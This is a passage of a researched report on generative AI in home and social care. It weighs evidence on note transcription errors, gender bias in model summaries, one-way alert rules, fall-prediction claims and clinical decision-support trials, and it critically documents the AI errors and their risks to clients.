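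Solihull, another English council, also reported large savings after a 12-week trial, but CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council* cautions that it is too early to understand the effects fully. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the effects of AI on society, found more varied results in its interviews. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

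Home care workers would probably be nearer the lower end because they log short visits and do not write four-hour assessments. If a log takes five minutes, a 63% cut saves about three. Clients benefit only if the employer lets the worker spend those minutes with them, but Morgan says some areas have used the time saved to give social workers more cases.

### From transcription to inference

"Paperwork" covers several kinds of output, and some of them contain judgements about the client. Suppose the 86-year-old woman tells her worker, "I haven't bothered with dinner since Sunday." An assistant could record this in four ways:

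| Output | Example | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "I haven't bothered with dinner since Sunday." | Nothing, if it recognises the words correctly |
| Summary | Has missed dinner since Sunday | A choice of what matters |
| Inference | Poor appetite, possibly low mood | An explanation |
| Suggested action | Encourage snacks at next visit | A recommendation |

The inference could be wrong, since the woman may have a sore mouth or an infection. The summary also presents her claim as fact, although she has dementia and may have eaten dinner and forgotten it. A worker who reads only the last two lines might offer her a biscuit and not call a doctor, even if she needs one.

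Staff in English councils are struggling with this distinction. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), draws on discussions with four technology suppliers and two sector organisations, and on a meeting of 54 people in August 2026. Contributors worried that records blur what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. They also worried that a summary could shape a practitioner's judgement even when she remains formally responsible for the decision. Councils asked for help telling transcription from inference. Lacey presents the briefing as early intelligence rather than formal research, so it is evidence of what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often summaries go wrong.

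Translation and search involve similar choices. A translation can make a vague complaint sound precise. A search for falls may miss a note that says "found on the floor", and the worker may then conclude that the client has never fallen.

### Errors in recordings of real care

An Austrian project tested this kind of software in nursing homes. Koeszegi (2026) describes 15 months of design work with 24 care workers and 19 residents. After four mock conversations, the researchers made 40 recordings of real care, which a language model turned into notes. All the notes contained useful information, but they also included irrelevant content and errors, some of which were incorrect inferences. A worker has to spend time editing out irrelevant content, but an error stays in the resident's record if she misses it.

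In a follow-up study, *From Generic to Personalized*, Kletter and Koeszegi (2026) ran the system in one care home for 22 weeks. Two care workers rated 17 reports and considered about three-quarters of the content usable on average. Most of the problems came from the microphone, which care workers wore on their clothing. It therefore picked up their voices more clearly than the residents', and the software often could not tell who was speaking. In eight of one worker's reports, an average of 21% of the lines mixed facts about the worker with facts about the resident. If a worker mentioned her own bad back, for example, the report could list it as the resident's. Home care conversations would present the same difficulty, and a television might add background noise.

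For one report, the computer ran out of memory while turning the speech into text, leaving no transcript. The language model still wrote that the resident had no complaints, no pain and no changes in mood or behaviour. The care worker rated the report four out of five and 90% usable, perhaps because the resident was well. Limiting AI to paperwork is supposed to prevent this kind of reassurance, but a paperwork tool produced it. Ordinary code could block a report when the transcript is empty, but a partial transcript would be harder to detect.

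These are small studies of a prototype. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied commercial tools in use, through 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the community interest company CASCAIDr (2026), which works on adult care law. The campaign group CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the institute found 85 authorities using AI transcription in social care, and that some official records contained false warnings that a person was suicidal. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute called councils' current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". Interviews can reveal such errors but can't establish how common they are.

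*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported similar problems with medicines in health care. In feedback on AI note-taking tools, users complained of misspelt drug names, wrong doses and invented medication details. In home care, a wrong dose in the notes could mislead the next worker, who may have no nurse to ask.

### What a summary leaves out

Rickman tested whether a language model summarises the same needs differently for men and women. He took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records and used a language model, Llama 3, to swap the gender in each one. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and everything else stayed the same. He then removed cases that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs that did not match, which left 617 pairs.

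Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Because the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference had to come from the model. Llama 3, made by Meta, showed no significant gender differences. Two older models showed some, and Google's Gemma showed the most:

| Language in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
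| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |

The totals for health terms differ by only 5–8%, but a single omission can matter a lot. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

The models seldom invented a diagnosis. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries. He did not check for other inventions, such as events that never happened. Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because every sentence in the summary may be true.

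Rickman used small models released in 2024 and records from one council, so his figures do not describe the tools on sale now. A buyer could still test those tools with his method by swapping the gender in a set of notes and comparing the summaries.

### How an omission can change a care decision

Another of Rickman's pairs shows how the harm could occur. Given the same notes about an 84-year-old living alone, Gemma described the man as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A council manager who had one assessment appointment left that week and read only the summaries would probably give it to the man.

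The missing detail could matter again months later, if a home care worker finds the woman confused and the office searches her record for an explanation. If "health complications" has replaced the "delirium" and "chest infection" in the original notes, the office won't learn that an infection made her confused last time, and may attribute the confusion to dementia and wait.

Rickman did not measure care decisions, so these consequences are plausible but unproven. He expects in-person assessments to correct some false impressions but thinks it optimistic to rely on them entirely. Omissions can also carry over from one summary to another. The Austrian system writes its weekly reports from the previous seven days' summaries, using the care worker's edited version where one exists. If Monday's summary leaves out a swollen ankle and nobody adds it back, the weekly report will not mention Monday's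 swelling either.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that the software only produces a draft. Morgan requires staff to edit every note and take ownership of it, and wants managers to check quality. How well these checks work is a separate question, but any assessment must also compare the draft with what people write without AI, because a tired worker typing notes at the end of a shift leaves things out too. Morgan says his council's records are now more detailed and accurate, but he chose the tool, so he is not a neutral judge.

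Rickman thinks language models should not be dismissed as a way to reduce paperwork. Because the models he tested differed so much, he wants regulators to require tests for bias. A council could then choose a model that passes. A ban also has risks. Lacey's contributors warned that if employers withhold AI, staff may use it anyway without supervision.

A stricter version of the view would allow transcripts but not summaries. This would avoid most of the errors that come from choosing what to include and drawing inferences, but it would also remove much of the time saving, because a transcript of a half-hour visit is far longer than the note a worker would write. Swindon saved time on write-ups by using a tool that generates assessments.

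Dictation is a better compromise for home care. The worker decides what matters and speaks her note after the visit, and the software turns it into text without adding explanations. She does not need to record the client, which avoids much of the difficulty over consent when a person with dementia cannot understand what the recording is for. However, the note would still lack anything she left out. And if she does not know that new sleepiness can be a sign of infection, she could dictate "sleepy this morning" without realizing that she should call someone.

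## The view that AI should raise alarms but never give reassurance

Some people would let software respond to the note about the 86-year-old woman's sleepiness, but only by adding a concern the worker did not have or making the response more urgent, such as changing "mention it to the manager" to "ring 111 now". It could never cancel a concern the worker had raised, make the response less urgent, or tell the worker that the client was well.

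Some existing tools already work roughly this way. With RESTORE2 mini, a worker who answers "yes" to any question goes to a senior colleague, whatever the other answers are. In the French system that became Presage Care, only the coordinating nurse can decide that an alert needs no action. Belmin and colleagues present this as a working procedure and do not defend it as a general rule. The full version of RESTORE2 differs because it includes reassuring advice for a total score of zero.

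### The case for the rule

People discover a false alert when they look at the client or phone the family, but a false reassurance goes unnoticed until the client gets worse, because nobody checks. The software's output is also based only on what the worker entered, so it is not a good reason to overrule a worker who can see the client and feels that something is wrong.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a worker would notice six of every ten clients who are deteriorating, the software would flag eight of the ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the software can raise alarms but not cancel the worker's concerns, a deteriorating client goes unnoticed only when both miss her. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so together they catch about nine in ten. If the software could also cancel the worker's concerns, a client would get help only when both agreed. The chance of that is 0.6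 × 0.8 = 0.48, so they would catch fewer than five in ten, which is worse than the worker alone.

In practice, the software works from the worker's notes, so the two will often miss the same people and the gain will be smaller. But the one-way rule can't push the total below the worker's own six in ten, as long as she stays as watchful as before.

### What the threshold does

The number of alerts the rule produces depends on where the agency sets the threshold. For example, an agency might have 1,000 clients, of whom 10 are deteriorating today. If the tool catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it raises about 58 alerts, of which 8 (14%) are correct, and misses 2 clients who are deteriorating.

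The middle row below shows this case. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for a higher and a lower threshold on the same tool. The last column assumes each alert takes five minutes to check.

| Threshold | Share of deteriorating clients caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are right | People missed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 15 | 5 (34%) | 5 | 1¼ hours |
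| Middle | 80% | 5% | 58 | 8 (14%) | 2 | 5 hours |
| Low | 90% | 15% | 158 | 9 (6%) | 1 | 13 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle would identify three more deteriorating clients and add about 43 alerts, which most managers would accept. Lowering it again to low would identify one more client and add 100 alerts. That is worthwhile only if missing one deteriorating client is worse than 99 false alarms, and if someone has eight more hours a day to check the alerts.

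The French developers used the F1 score to balance the two kinds of error. Here it is highest at the high threshold, at 0.40, compared with 0.24 at the middle threshold and 0.11 at the low. An agency that used the F1 score to choose its threshold would miss half of the people who needed help.

The French results resemble the middle row. The software raised an alert before 38 of the 46 emergency visits (83%), but only 9.4% of its 405 alerts preceded one. A low share of correct alerts is normal when the event is rare, and the tool can still be useful, since a nurse may think it worth making ten phone calls to find one sick client.

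### Cera's claims about outcomes

A tool can predict falls accurately without preventing any, because the prediction may arrive too late, staff may ignore it, or nobody may know what to do about it. Cera's publicity often puts claims about predicting falls next to claims about preventing them. Neither the 83% nor the 97% accuracy figure for its falls tool shows that anyone fell less often. The Independent's *Use of AI software that predicts falls and illnesses* reports that the 97% figure came from pilots.

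The best-documented claim about falls comes from a small pilot by Cera in northern England and central Scotland. According to LBC's *AI could cut the number of elderly people falling at home*, the 134 clients had 29 falls in the fortnight before the pilot and 23 after staff began using the tool, a reduction of 20.69%. That percentage is misleadingly precise, because the difference is only six falls. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. LBC mentions no comparison group, and if Cera chose clients because they had recently fallen, the number of falls would probably have dropped anyway.

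NHS England makes much larger claims, crediting the software with cutting hospitalisations by up to 70% and preventing as many as 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day. At 5,000 alerts a day, two in every five would have to prevent a fall or an admission to reach 2,000. Yet Cera's own researchers put the weekly chance of a fall at no more than 6% among clients at moderate or high risk.

The daily figure also adds up to 730,000 falls and admissions a year. According to Digital Health's *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy* (2023), the tool could predict around 10,000 fall-related hospitalisations a year if it covered every person over 65 receiving social care in England. The two figures could both be right, because most falls do not lead to a hospital stay and the newer software also looks for illness. But a council or health body should see the calculation before it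 pays for the software.

The Independent's *The AI app that is helping cut NHS hospital admissions by half* reports that Cera's app halved admissions among high-risk people over 65. Faculty, which built the admissions model and so has an interest in the result, makes the same claim and says the model predicts 80% of hospitalisations one to seven days ahead. A buyer should also ask what Cera compared these admissions with. People flagged when they are at their worst tend to improve even without help, so comparing high-risk clients with their own recent past would exaggerate the benefit.

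### The French trial

Belmin and colleagues measured outcomes as well as accuracy. After 131 alerts, the coordinating nurse arranged for the client's own nurse or GP to step in, and two emergency visits followed (1.5%). After the other 274 alerts, nobody stepped in, and 36 emergency visits followed (13%).

The difference is striking, but the researchers did not randomly assign which alerts received a response. Professionals stepped in after 98% of alerts at one small site with 16 clients, and after about 24% at the other two, so some of the difference may come from the towns, the clients or the local doctors. A client who went to hospital an hour after the alert, before the nurse could arrange anything, would also count as having received no help, which would exaggerate the benefit. But if nurses chose the clients who sounded most ill, the comparison would understate it. One of the researchers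 worked for Presage, which makes the system.

Later studies of the system have the same weakness. *Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device* describes a six-month trial in seven French facilities with no control group, and *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* analyzes existing data. Both add experience with the system, but neither can show what would have happened without it.

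### Controlled trials

The most relevant randomised trial took place in Denmark. *Structured decision support to prevent hospitalisations* (2023) tested PATINA, an algorithm that alerts home care nurses to older clients at risk of going into hospital. Twenty area teams began without it and switched to it at randomly assigned times, a design called a stepped wedge. The researchers followed 2,464 clients for 30 days after the algorithm first identified them.

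With the tool, 118 of 1,248 clients went into hospital, compared with 102 of 1,216 without it. The researchers found no reduction in first admissions, and their estimate is compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 40% rise. However, readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital fell by 59%, contacts with GPs rose by 140%, and use of temporary care rose by 150%.

The alerts changed what staff did, but the trial did not show a benefit on its primary outcome. The fall in readmissions was one of seven comparisons, but it is too large to dismiss as chance. It may mean that alerts are most useful just after a hospital stay, when a nurse has a clear reason to act. Another trial should test this before an agency relies on it.

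In Wales, researchers gave GPs software that scored patients' risk of an emergency admission. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* covered 32 practices and 230,099 people. Emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department attendances by 3%, and costs by £76 a person. The software scored GPs' whole patient lists rather than home care clients, so the result may not carry over. Still, it shows that telling professionals who is at risk can increase hospital use.

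Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability*, randomised 313 pairs of Canadian home care clients and family carers. One group received motion sensors, door alarms and similar devices that sent alerts to the family. The researchers found no significant effect on moves into long-term care, but they had planned for 480 pairs, and the pandemic disrupted the trial. Because the alerts went to relatives, the result provides little evidence of how a nurse would have responded to them.

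An Australian project shows why uncontrolled results deserve suspicion. It trained care home staff to spot early deterioration and gave them equipment and decision aids. In a pilot at one home, hospital admissions fell by 19%. *The impact of a multi-component hospital avoidance programme* (White, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an expanded version in a randomised trial of 11 homes and found no significant benefit, though Covid-19 strained staffing during the trial and may have weakened the programme. Randomised trials of deterioration tools are rare. The review *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* found only one among 26 studies.

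### Too many alerts

In the illustration, the middle threshold wrongly flags 5% of well clients every day. If each day's errors were independent, almost four in five well clients would have at least one false alarm within a month. In practice, the same people would trigger repeated alerts, because the software would mistake lasting habits, such as eating little and sleeping late, for signs of illness. Staff who have repeatedly checked on a client and found nothing wrong will be slower to respond to the next alert, a problem known as alert fatigue. ConsumerAffairs, reporting on the National Council on Aging's research, warns that repeated false alarms waste carers' time and reduce their trust in the system.

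Supporters can reply that an agency can set the alert threshold and group repeated alerts about one client. The French system produced only 22 to 49 alerts a month for 206 clients, and Belmin and colleagues think professionals responded to them partly because the number was manageable.

Ranking alerts is riskier. If the software ranks a worker's own concern fortieth and the nurse only gets through thirty items, the concern has in effect been dismissed. An agency that lets AI raise alarms but never give reassurance would keep workers' concerns out of the ranking and have a person answer each one.

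### Ambulances and the harm of hospital

A tool that can only make a response more urgent will send some people to hospital who would have been better off at home, and this harms frail people. White and colleagues list declines in physical function and thinking among the risks of emergency transfer, and cite research suggesting that earlier care could avoid up to 60% of such transfers from care homes. According to Belmin and colleagues, the loss of function can last a long time.

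More contact with professionals doesn't always prevent trips to the emergency department. *Seniors more likely to visit the ER after nurse's home care visit* (Depko, 2018) reports that home care patients in Ontario were more likely to go to an emergency department on the evening after a nurse's visit, especially with non-urgent problems. The nurses may have visited because the patients were already unwell. But a nurse who finds a problem just before the GP closes may also have nowhere else to send the patient.

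Avoiding hospital can be just as harmful. *Prevention of AcuTe admIssioN algorithm (PATINA)* notes that an acute admission can be appropriate and save a life (Fournaise, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2021).

Supporters of the rule can answer much of this objection by pointing out that an alarm need not mean calling an ambulance. Outside clear emergencies, the software would alert a nurse, who could look into the matter and decide on a less urgent response. The New York trial of home health aides reported in *Home Health Aides Caring for Adults With Heart Failure* (Sterling, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support. The researchers let half the aides message a nurse and asked all of them whether they had called 911 when better access to a supervisor or doctor could have prevented the call.

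The share of aides who reported such a call fell from 51% to 34% among those who could message a nurse, and rose from 42% to 54% among those who had only the heart failure course. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, though neither change was significant alone. The researchers suggest that the course may have made aides quicker to recognise symptoms without giving them an easier way to reach anyone. An AI alarm could have the same effect if the worker who receives it has nobody to ring.

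### Silence as reassurance

Under this rule, workers can still treat the absence of an alert as a good sign. It does provide some information, which makes it tempting to rely on. In the French trial, an emergency visit followed 1.7% of all logged home visits, but only 0.4% of those without an alert. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.6% of home visits without an alert were not followed by an emergency visit, but the figure would be 98.3% for a tool that never raised an alert. Eight of the 46 emergency visits came without an alert. Aides also logged only 56% of their home visits, so there was often no alert because the software had received nothing to assess.

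This weakens the claim that the one-way rule can't make things worse. Suppose the worker from the earlier example relaxes and notices only three deteriorating clients in ten. Her notes also become less detailed, so the software catches four in ten. Together they would catch 5.8 in ten, slightly fewer than the six she used to catch alone.

The app can reduce the danger by asking for the worker's own view before it shows any alert, and by marking a visit with no entry as "not assessed". The agency can count the concerns workers raise without an alert. If that number drops after the software arrives, managers should find out whether clients are healthier or workers have stopped looking for problems.

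### A trial that would settle the question

A useful trial would randomly assign whole agency branches, because workers in one branch share clients and habits. *DIVERT-Collaboration Action Research and Evaluation (CARE) Trial Protocol* (Costa, Schumacher and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned trial of this kind across several Canadian provinces, so the design is practical in home care. The programme combines a risk score with help in managing heart and lung disease. An earlier pilot cut the absolute risk of an emergency visit by 20% over seven months, according to *Lessons learned implementing and managing the DIVERT-CARE trial*. Because the programme combines the two, this result cannot show how much the score contributes.

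To isolate the effect of the alarms, the trial would need three groups: one that continues with usual care, one whose workers can call a nurse but have no AI, and one with the same nurse and the one-way alerts. If the last two groups did equally well, the agency should pay for the nurse and leave out the software.

The software would run silently in the first two groups so researchers could compare clients with the same risk scores. They would count ambulance calls, deaths, loss of function and concerns workers raised unprompted. Clinicians who did not know a client's group would judge whether each admission was avoidable and whether someone should have sought help sooner.

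The trial would have to be large. In Denmark, about 8.4% of the clients the algorithm flagged went into hospital within 30 days under usual care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in that rate, researchers would need about 3,900 flagged clients in each group, and more to allow for similarities between clients of the same branch. Few agencies could supply that many, but one of Cera's size probably could.

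## The view that AI should advise care workers on symptoms and next steps

An alarm can alert a home care worker that something may be wrong, but she still has to work out what to do. Some people want the assistant to help with that too. Given the Tuesday note about the 86-year-old woman, it could prompt the worker to check whether the woman wakes fully when spoken to, explain that new sleepiness can be a sign of infection, and recommend calling the nurse that morning.

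The argument starts from how seldom a care worker can reach anyone with clinical training. She has to judge a client's sleepiness with or without help. Supporters therefore compare the assistant with what she would do without it, which on a busy morning might be to write "sleepy" in the log and leave. A nurse at the bedside would be better than either, but the worker doesn't have that option.

### Workers who already ask chatbots

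Some care workers already use AI this way, without their employers' supervision. *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025), a University of Oxford white paper from the project that also produced the careworkers' statement, draws on interviews with care workers. Interviewees often described people using generative AI to check a client's symptoms and get ideas about possible conditions. Many of those who used AI worried that they did not fully understand its limits or might breach someone's privacy.

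The white paper gives no counts, so the interviews show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Many of the workers had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure about the policies or had other systems to support them.

One of the white paper's examples is a question about how to help someone up after a fall. A chatbot's answer may sound reasonable but not be the safest method, and a worker who followed it could lift a client with a broken hip. A public chatbot also lacks the client's care plan and cannot hand the question over to the on-call manager. The agency would have no record of the advice if something went wrong.

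A supervised assistant that has access to the care plan, keeps a log and offers a route to the on-call manager could fix much of this. Each answer would probably be safer than a public chatbot's, but the total harm also depends on how many questions workers ask.

Suppose an agency's workers ask a public chatbot 100 questions about symptoms a week, and four of the answers are dangerously reassuring. The agency then introduces an assistant with half the error rate, but because it is on every worker's phone, they now ask 500 questions a week and get ten dangerous answers. Whether clients are worse off depends on what the workers would have done about the additional 400 questions. The assistant probably helps if they would have guessed, but if they would have phoned the office, it has replaced a person who could ask to speak to the client. An agency can check whether the assistant is replacing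 these calls by counting them before and after the launch.

### The "workforce multiplier"

The National Council on Aging calls AI a "workforce multiplier" for home care. It argues that AI would take over routine tasks so that workers could spend more of their limited hours on the human side of care. The argument is about time, although the phrase can also suggest software that lets an aide do some of a nurse's work.

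The National Council on Aging maps 20 frontline tasks, some of which do involve advice. Apps that analyse photos could help a worker assess a wound she is caring for. Sensi.AI, a commercial product, analyses sound in the home for early signs of agitation in people with dementia, then sends the worker coaching on how to respond. But for observing and reporting changes in a client's condition, the task closest to the Tuesday note, the only benefit the council lists is transcription that leaves more time for other work.

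The council also wants health-monitoring tools to be an extra source of information, "not the final authority", and alerts about agitation to prompt further assessment. These conditions are easy to meet in a clinic, where a colleague is next door. But if the woman's worker rings the office and nobody answers, the advice on her screen is the only advice she has, and it becomes the final authority despite the policy. The shortage of people to ask is the best reason for giving her an assistant, but it also makes the assistant hard to supervise.

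Scott Code, a technology specialist at LeadingAge, an American association of non-profits that serve older people, argues more directly for helping workers with their skills. He says generative AI could narrow the gap between stronger and weaker staff, because research shows that lower performers often gain the most, provided that employers give them access and training. That seems plausible in home care. A worker who does not know that new sleepiness matters has more to gain from advice than one who does, but she is also less likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

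### What Hey Geraldine's figures measure

England's best-known example is Hey Geraldine, Peterborough council's assistant based on an occupational therapist's knowledge. The Department of Health and Social Care says it saved staff around 15 minutes per interaction. That comes to about 300 hours over the 1,200 questions it answered.

Neither figure measures safety, because a wrong answer counts towards the 1,200 and can save as much time as a right one. The department does not explain how the council measured the saving, what staff asked, or whether any of them were home care workers. Occupational therapists help people manage everyday tasks, often with equipment such as grab rails, so many of the questions were probably less urgent than whether a sleepy client needs a doctor. The council could test the assistant's accuracy by asking several occupational therapists to grade a sample of its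 answers, mixed with answers from colleagues, without telling them which came from the assistant.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Stronger evidence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested Penda's AI Consult tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool showed a green tick if it found no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, but they could still reject the advice.

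Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently. The study covered 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of all four kinds:

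| Type of error | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history and examining the patient | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. When the tool's final rating for the diagnosis was green, meaning it had flagged no problem, the doctors still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits. When the final rating for treatment was green, they found a treatment error in 33.6%. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A home care worker who saw the same tick might well think the client was fine.

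The doctors' ratings were imprecise, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the doctors and employed several of the researchers, which gives it an interest in the result.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

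A later randomised trial looked at patients' health more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients, treated by 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, according to the medical news service ReachMD. Because failures were so rare, the trial could have detected a halving of the failure rate but could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the tool is safe and improved clinicians' decisions.

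Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90% of them safe and appropriate, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. A trained clinician has a reasonable chance of recognising a bad alert among the rest and ignoring it.

### From clinicians to care workers

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. They examine patients, order tests, diagnose and prescribe, and AI Consult gives them a second opinion on their own decisions. A home care worker with 75 hours of training would often receive the assistant's opinion before forming her own, and would have little to check it against.

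Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, a sign that an infant might have a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A home care worker would have had no stethoscope, would not have known what the sound meant, and could not have referred the child to a specialist.

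Penda's patients were also much younger than most home care clients. In the 2025 study their median age was about 21, and roughly three-quarters were 32 or younger. The results therefore provide almost no evidence of how the tool would handle an 86-year-old with dementia whose only sign of a chest infection is a poor appetite.

Even the clinicians needed a lot of persuading to act on the alerts. In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share among clinicians who could see the alerts then fell to 20%. An infant in the AI group died during the introductory period after the tool had produced several red alerts, including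 advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A home care agency would have to provide the same coaching to workers who rarely visit the office and often leave within a year or two.

The result for history-taking is the most encouraging for home care, because errors fell most there and a care worker can ask a client what has changed without a clinical qualification. But the doctors judged only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians using AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better questions.

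### Advice ranked by risk

"Advice" covers everything from reading out a line of the care plan to telling a worker which tablet to withhold. The table runs from the least risky kind to the most:

| Kind of advice | Example for the Tuesday visit | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the care plan | "Her plan says she stands unaided." | The plan is out of date |
| Asking the next observation question | "Does she wake fully when you speak to her?" | Questions delay an urgent call |
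| Suggesting urgency | "Ring the nurse this morning." | She needed an ambulance |
| Naming a likely cause | "This looks like a urine infection." | People stop looking for other causes |
| Advising on medication | "Leave out her sleeping tablet tonight." | She gets the wrong treatment |

The order is approximate and depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do and whether anyone has a chance to catch it first. Explaining a care plan is usually safe, but if the client has trouble swallowing, a mistake about how to thicken her drinks could make her choke. The software should quote that part of the plan word for word.

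Questions are useful because the worker's answers help whoever makes the decision. If the woman does not wake fully, the nurse needs to know that more than a theory about why. The software should stop asking as soon as it finds a red flag.

Advice on urgency can follow the one-way rule for alarms and still give the worker a next step. An agency's nurse could set a minimum response for each symptom and let the assistant recommend a faster response but never a slower one.

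Naming a cause is riskier, and the worker does not need one to ring for help. If she tells the nurse "the app thinks it's a urine infection" and types it in the log, the next people involved may start from that assumption. The assistant can instead explain that new sleepiness in an older person can have several serious causes and that a clinician should find out which one is responsible.

Medication advice belongs at the top of the scale because a worker can act on it within seconds and cannot always undo the result. Reminders are different because they carry out a decision somebody has already made. The National Council on Aging describes a smart pill system that dispenses recommended doses at set times and prevents overdoses, and cites a peer-reviewed study in which people took their medicines more reliably. Telling a worker to skip, crush or double a dose is a new decision, which a pharmacist,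 nurse or doctor should make.

### Where supporters draw the line

Most supporters want a person to have the final say. Korom and colleagues left every decision to the clinician. Robert Espinoza and Nicole Howell, who worked on the council's reports, write in Generations, a journal on ageing, that the experts they consulted overwhelmingly rejected the idea that AI could or should replace human judgement. The experts saw more value in using AI to train workers and help them make balanced decisions. AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, says human oversight is "not optional".

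The University of Oxford white paper sets the broader condition that AI must support, and not undermine, the values of care, including independence, dignity, and choice and control. Medically sound advice could fail to meet this condition. For example, if the woman likes a glass of sherry before bed and understands the risk, advising the worker to hide the bottle would disregard her choice.

These conditions leave open whether an assistant may name a likely cause or tell a worker that a call can wait. The condition that "the worker decides" fits every row of the table, including the last. CareXM sets a clearer limit by giving its assistant's guidance to a triage nurse, who then speaks to the caller. An agency without a nurse on call would have to set limits based on the kind of advice instead.

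### A wider role without training or pay

Critics object that this advice adds to care workers' duties. When an assistant asks a worker to count a client's breaths, take her blood pressure and choose between the GP and 111, it gives the worker part of a nurse's job. In the United States, home health and personal care aides earn a median wage of $34,900 a year, and 36% of home care workers live in or near poverty, according to the National Council on Aging. AARP says AI will reduce the strain on care workers only if its designers intend it to supplement the workers' existing responsibilities and not "redistribute or intensify" them.

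The extra work also takes time. At Penda, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The same extra time would take up more than a tenth of a home care worker's half-hour visit. She would have to rush the woman's wash or stay late, quite possibly unpaid.

Supporters can reply that workers already make many of these judgements, with no extra pay and little training, so advice would only make them better informed. That is a fair answer for a question about whether a client is drinking, but not for blood pressure readings or assessing a wound from a photo, which many workers do not do now. A reasonable rule is that if an agency would train workers for a task without the app, it should also train them before they do it with the app, and pay them for the added responsibility.

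The assistant might provide some of the training itself. During the Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed about the same among those who could not. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned from them. But software can correct only what the worker enters. It can remind her to count breaths for a full minute, but a trainer has to watch her to check that she does it correctly.

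Both Code and the council make training a condition of their support, and the council also calls for better pay and career advancement. In England, many employers will struggle to provide even the training. In *Clear the fog*, a blog post for the health think tank the Nuffield Trust, Lobont (2026) points to huge inconsistency in care workers' skills and training. He adds that most care providers are small and lack the office staff to vet AI products properly, so they risk buying tools that are unsafe or of little use.

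The careworkers' statement asked employers to accept full responsibility for harm when a worker has followed procedures correctly. An agency that introduces an advisory assistant should say in writing that this responsibility extends to harm when a worker has followed the assistant's advice. The agency should also protect a worker who ignores the advice and calls for help, because a worker who fears blame for an unnecessary 999 call has a strong reason to accept any answer that lets her wait.

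## Errors with frail and cognitively impaired clients

How much harm an advisory assistant can do depends on how often it is wrong about home care clients. These clients are older than the patients in most tests of medical AI, and more of them have several illnesses at once or cannot say how they feel. A better model would prevent some of the resulting errors, but others occur because nobody has given the software the information it needs.

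### Illness without the textbook signs

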